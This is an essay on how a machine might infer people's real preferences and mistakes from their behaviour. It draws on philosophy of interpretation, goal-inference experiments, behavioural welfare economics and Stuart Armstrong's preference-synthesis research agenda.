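A friend who saw the student's delight at the late schedule would probably say the student was making a mistake, and most other people would agree. People judge one another's wants and errors like this all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think people must share normative assumptions that a machine cannot learn from behaviour alone. If somebody could write these assumptions down, a machine could use them. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed candidates, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

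### What philosophers assume about a stranger

Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a stranger's language from scratch. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, his basic evidence is which sentences the stranger accepts as true. Suppose the stranger says the same short sentence whenever it rains. The sentence could mean that it is raining, or it could mean that the sun is out, in which case the stranger is wrong every time. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should prefer the first reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists two forms of the principle, coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence means that a speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence means that they are mostly true.

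David Lewis extended the problem to wants. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's constraints matter most here. Under *rationalisation*, the beliefs and wants we attribute to Karl must make his behaviour a sensible way of getting what he wants. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe and want what we would if we had lived his life.

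Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), this stance relies on a principle of rationality much like Lewis's rationalisation: agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs.

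Suppose someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains. Most people would say they want to stay dry, but there are stranger explanations, and each assumption rules out different ones:

| Explanation | If beliefs are mostly true | If people act sensibly on their beliefs and wants | If people want what we would in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get wet, but always does the opposite of what would help | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
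| Wants to get wet, and thinks umbrellas let the rain through | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Wants nothing at all | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Wants to hold an umbrella in the rain for its own sake | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

In the anti-rational reading, the person always does the opposite of what would help. Requiring true beliefs does not rule this out, because the person knows exactly what umbrellas do. Requiring people to act sensibly does rule it out, but the person could still want to get wet and have a false belief about umbrellas. Even both requirements together allow a person who wants nothing, since someone without wants cannot act against them.

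Lewis's principle of charity excludes all four explanations, but only by having the machine assume that Karl wants what we would want, which gives it most of his reward function before it observes him. The machine also needs a definition of "we". If "we" means its designers, and they all dislike rain, it may misunderstand someone who enjoys walking in the rain.

The principle of rationality can also exclude too much. Suppose the umbrella's owner leaves it at home one wet morning and gets soaked. If people always act sensibly, the owner must not have minded getting wet, or must have expected a dry day. If people only usually act sensibly, the owner may have forgotten the umbrella, but the principle doesn't identify which mornings are the exceptions. It can therefore rule out the idea that someone acts against their own wishes all their life, but it is little help in judging whether a particular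 odd choice was a mistake.

McCarthy studied Davidson's and Lewis's constraints formally and found that if they allow any interpretation of a language, even a simple one, they allow many incompatible ones. McCarthy argues that a fairly modest set of principles could resolve the ambiguities that naturally arise.

Lewis later changed the question in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), calling his original version unduly individualistic because Karl is not the only one of his kind. Other people can then provide evidence about Karl. If a certain brain state usually makes people avoid something, it may be an aversion in Karl too, even when he fails to avoid the thing. This could help identify a lapse peculiar to Karl, but it would help less with a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as starting papers too late.

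### How people infer goals from movement

Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. The researchers built a model of an observer for each explanation. In all three models, the observer assumes that people prefer short routes and choose between actions by the Boltzmann formula, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely goal.

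In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, 16 people saw more of the path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Correlation with people's judgements during the movement | Correlation with people's judgements looking back |
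|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal and moves erratically | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It can change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may go somewhere else on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb in the last row involves almost no reasoning about plans, yet it did nearly as well as the best model. It fell short mainly in trials where the alien walked around a wall despite a gap in it. The alien's next steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but people thought A nearly twice as likely, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb missed this. The trials are decent evidence that people do infer goals by assuming efficient plans, at least when they watch a dot move through a maze.

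The model's estimate of how reliably the alien chose also depended on which goals the model could represent. In the first experiment, the best value of β was 0.5 if the model assumed a fixed goal and 2 if it allowed the goal to change. With a fixed goal, the model has to explain a detour caused by a change of mind as a mistake. A machine could misread a person's detour in the same way if its model did not include the person's reason for it.

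The researchers had helped the participants by telling them that the alien was intelligent and heading for a goal. The study also compared people with models, so it shows what people assume about agents but not how often they are right about real ones.

Infants seem to make a similar assumption. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which six-month-olds interpreted simple human movements as directed at a goal and expected the person to keep pursuing it. Other experiments found that infants between six and twelve months old expect even moving shapes to take the most efficient route, including after an obstacle changes. According to Liu and Spelke (2017), children as young as five work out people's beliefs and desires by assuming people plan their actions to gain as much as possible. Liu and Spelke say the origins of this ability are an open question.

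The assumption that agents act efficiently appears so early that it probably does not come from books or teaching, though babies can learn a lot by watching people for six months. This assumption would be enough to rule out the anti-rational reading. But these experiments are evidence only that babies expect efficiency, not that they recognise when an inefficient agent has made a mistake.

People agree less when they have to decide what counts as a mistake. Besides the disagreements between Americans and Indians and over the Allais paradox, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and work on the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to overlook their own biases. They conclude that any account of someone's wants and mistakes contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture, their personality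 and how the issue was put to them. They argue that, for the same reason, a machine cannot simply adopt people's own assessments of how rational they are.

### Cake at the front, fruit at the back

Economists have the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally assumed that people are better off with whatever they would choose, but choices can depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. These choices do not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

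Energy companies sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to calling this a mistake, because the cheapest tariff is the best option whatever the customer's tastes.

In a harder case from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a cafeteria manager has to decide which food to put at the front of the counter. In Infante and colleagues' version, a customer called Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. The manager would like to give Joe what he really wants.

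*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Joe sometimes chooses cake and sometimes fruit, so neither ranks higher. To settle the ranking, an economist may drop choices made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If Joe took the cake only on days when a pillar hid the fruit, dropping those days would rank fruit above cake. If he saw both foods every day, the economist would have no choices to drop and would have to leave the two unranked.

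This method has the advantage that nobody has to guess what Joe is trying to achieve. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* makes the same case for it, arguing that assumptions about people's underlying objectives may be impossible to verify. But somebody still has to decide when a person's attention is impaired, and every arrangement of the counter draws attention to something.

The method also cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time. The student never starts early when both starts are possible, so the method ranks the late start higher. An economist could drop these choices because the student misjudged the work, but would then have no choices left to learn from.

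Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with suitable extra assumptions about what people want, choices can reveal both people's preferences and the ways they fail to act on them. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. Infante and colleagues explain that Kőszegi and Rabin's method uses bets to infer beliefs. If people prefer more money to less, and a better chance of winning to a worse one, their bets show how likely they think an event is. The economist compares these beliefs with how often the event happens, then works out what people would have chosen with correct beliefs.

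Suppose Joe thinks the food at the front is usually fresher. His bets suggest that he gives it an 80% chance of being fresh and the food at the back a 20% chance, but the real chance is 50% for both. Freshness is worth 3 to him, and fruit is otherwise worth 1 more than cake.

| Situation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | Joe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the front, Joe's beliefs | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 | Cake |
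| Fruit at the front, Joe's beliefs | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 | Fruit |
| Either display, correct beliefs | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | Fruit |

Joe's choice of cake was therefore a mistake, and the manager should put the fruit at the front. But if Joe knows that the food at the front is no fresher and takes it anyway, his bets reveal no mistake and the method cannot help the manager. The method also assumes that people bet to make money, so a football fan who bets on their own team out of loyalty would appear to have a false belief about its chances.

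### Is there a rational Joe inside Joe?

Infante and colleagues doubt that Joe has a real preference that the manager could discover. They object to *preference purification*, which means working out what someone would choose if they made no reasoning errors and treating that as what they want. Sunstein and Thaler, for instance, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

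They imagine SuperReasoner, who has all these abilities but is otherwise like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health, so even perfect reasoning may rank neither food above the other. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and if reasoning ranks neither higher, taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. In that case, Joe's choice would still depend on which food is at the front even after his errors were removed.

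If a rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to invent one. Infante and colleagues argue that the manager may have no way of discovering this ranking, and that it would hardly count as a preference Joe already had.

The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's method, which draws no conclusion when choices reverse for no identifiable reason. It is also weaker in the student's case, because the student has a false belief about how long papers take and might well choose differently without it. Joe's case is different because he may not be wrong about anything.

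The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, agrees that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether someone's preferences fit together, not how they were formed. On this view, purified preferences need not come from an inner agent. But always taking the fruit and always taking the cake are equally consistent, so the manager still needs another reason to favour one.

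Purification matters most when someone must act for a person they cannot consult. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor whose patient is unconscious but once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor would fit a version of prospect theory to the answers, remove the extra weight on losses and the distorted probabilities, and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model. Applying the same correction to the person who refused to risk £100 to win £110 would mean treating their caution as a bias, which their choices alone could not establish.

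### Asking people to find their own mistakes

People could instead decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes. A machine could learn from their regrets, their self-criticism and their advice to others not to do what they did. For example, if the student tells younger students to start six weeks before the deadline, that is some evidence that the student considers their own late starts a mistake. But people may give more cautious advice than they would want to follow, since they take some of the blame if the advice turns out badly but don't have to give up any free time to follow it.

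A more careful approach is to show people their own inconsistencies. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and had a chance to reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had picked. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes, and that an observer can find out which ones. It is weaker evidence about choices to which no agreed rule applies.

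Even when a rule shows that something is wrong, it may not show which choice to change. Leonard Savage, who helped to develop the standard theory of rational choice, discussed a version of the Allais paradox with four gambles. Each can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
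| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. The table shows why this breaks Savage's own theory. Tickets 12–100 give the same prize in gambles 1 and 2, and the same prize in gambles 3 and 4, so under the theory they shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage decided that the original preference for gamble 4 had been an error, but someone else could have restored consistency by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead. The table also frames the choice, making it easy to ignore the shared tickets and to forget that gamble 1 is the only one that guarantees a prize.

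It can also matter when people reflect. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. If the snack will arrive on a hungry afternoon, someone who is hungry now may know better what they will want, even though the choice after lunch may seem more considered. A machine that asks people for their considered judgement therefore has to decide when to ask.

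### Building a person's preferences

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for turning all these conflicting judgements into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inference, but people must give it the right assumptions and a method for combining the preferences it infers.

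Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, which are simple comparisons in a person's own mental picture of a situation, such as wishing to be rich and not poor. The machine would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, because long ones could create new preferences. It would weight each preference by its strength, with less weight for extreme or unfamiliar situations. People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These would raise or lower the weights before the machine added everything up. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises this as working from the top down and updating the procedure after each level.

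Suppose Joe prefers cake for its taste, with a weight of 3, and fruit for his health, with a weight of 2. He also wishes he cared more about his health. If the machine adds 0.5 to the weight on health, cake still wins by 3 to 2.5, but if it doubles the weight, fruit wins by 4 to 3. The machine could ask Joe how much his wish should count, but it would then need a weight for his answer.

Armstrong accepts that there are many ways to combine preferences, and hopes that which one is chosen will not matter much as long as the result avoids disasters. This seems reasonable for Joe, who will be fine with either food. But the choice of method could matter a lot to someone whose religious ideals conflict with most of what they enjoy.

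The agenda partly avoids Infante and colleagues' objection because the machine constructs a set of preferences, and Armstrong does not claim that a finished set already exists inside the person. But this means there is no true set to check the result against. Armstrong also expects that if a machine told us what we really prefer, we would almost inevitably disagree, and he lists this among the plan's unsolved problems.

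Armstrong later worked on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike the ones where it was learned. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. A machine that had learned from ordinary life what people call a mistake would likewise have to extend that concept to unfamiliar choices, such as whether to let an AI system run one's business.

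### Which reports should the machine trust?

Each of these methods uses one kind of judgement to correct another, so it needs a rule for which judgements to trust. If the student says that starting late was a mistake, the machine must decide whether to trust that judgement. It could ask the student how reliable their self-criticism is, or ask a friend or a psychologist, but it would then need a reason to trust those answers. More reports can't settle this by themselves, because each is more behaviour to interpret.

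In favourable conditions, a very small assumption is enough. Suppose the student and a friend each judge whether 1,000 of the student's choices were mistakes. Each is right with the same probability, q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose two people independently judge whether each choice was a mistake, and each is right with probability q. If they agree about 68% of the choices, q is either 0.8 or 0.2. More judgements would not show which, because two people who are usually right agree as often as two who are usually wrong. The machine does not need to be told how reliable people are, but it must assume that they are right more often than not, which makes q 0.8. If mistakes are as common as good choices, then when both people call a choice a mistake, the odds that it was one are 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1.

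This works only if their errors are independent. If the student and the friend both think papers take two weeks, they will agree that the late start was sensible, and both will be wrong. The machine would wrongly take their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. It can discover some shared errors from other evidence, such as records of how long papers take, but no such record shows whether people in general give too much or too little weight to their health.

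The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer for the student and the friend to give. If Joe has no fixed preference between cake and fruit, it doesn't matter how reliable his judgement is. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, when they should give it, and how long they should think first.

A decision about which choices count as mistakes may take only a sentence to write down and still have large effects. The rule "Trust what people say after lunch" would change the snacks of every worker who picks a chocolate bar in the late afternoon and an apple after lunch. A machine with this rule and a machine with the opposite rule could both learn each person's preferences from data, but they would reach different conclusions about the same people.

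### Would it help to look inside the brain?

Lewis assumed that we know every physical fact about Karl, including everything in his brain, and still needed constraints to work out what Karl wants. Brain data might still answer some narrower questions, such as whether Joe noticed the fruit. An economist using Bernheim and Rangel's method could then drop the choices he made without noticing it, and would not have to guess from the position of a pillar. But the data would not show whether those choices ought to count.

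Brain activity has no labels, as in Alice's poker game, but Armstrong suggests working out what it represents from what it predicts. If a pattern of activity reliably predicts how close the cake is, it probably represents that distance. Armstrong warns that a complicated enough combination of signals could appear to match almost anything. Wants are harder to identify this way than beliefs, because no fact outside the person corresponds to them. The observer can check them only against what the person does and says, which is the same evidence the observer was trying to interpret.

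Armstrong's agenda uses people's mental models to get around the proof that behaviour is not enough to learn their values. But he acknowledges that treating parts of those models as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

Brain recordings could also support Infante and colleagues' view, if they showed that nothing in Joe's brain ranks cake above fruit, or fruit above cake, until he sees the counter. The manager would then know that Joe had no hidden preference to respect, but would still have to put either the cake or the fruit at the front.
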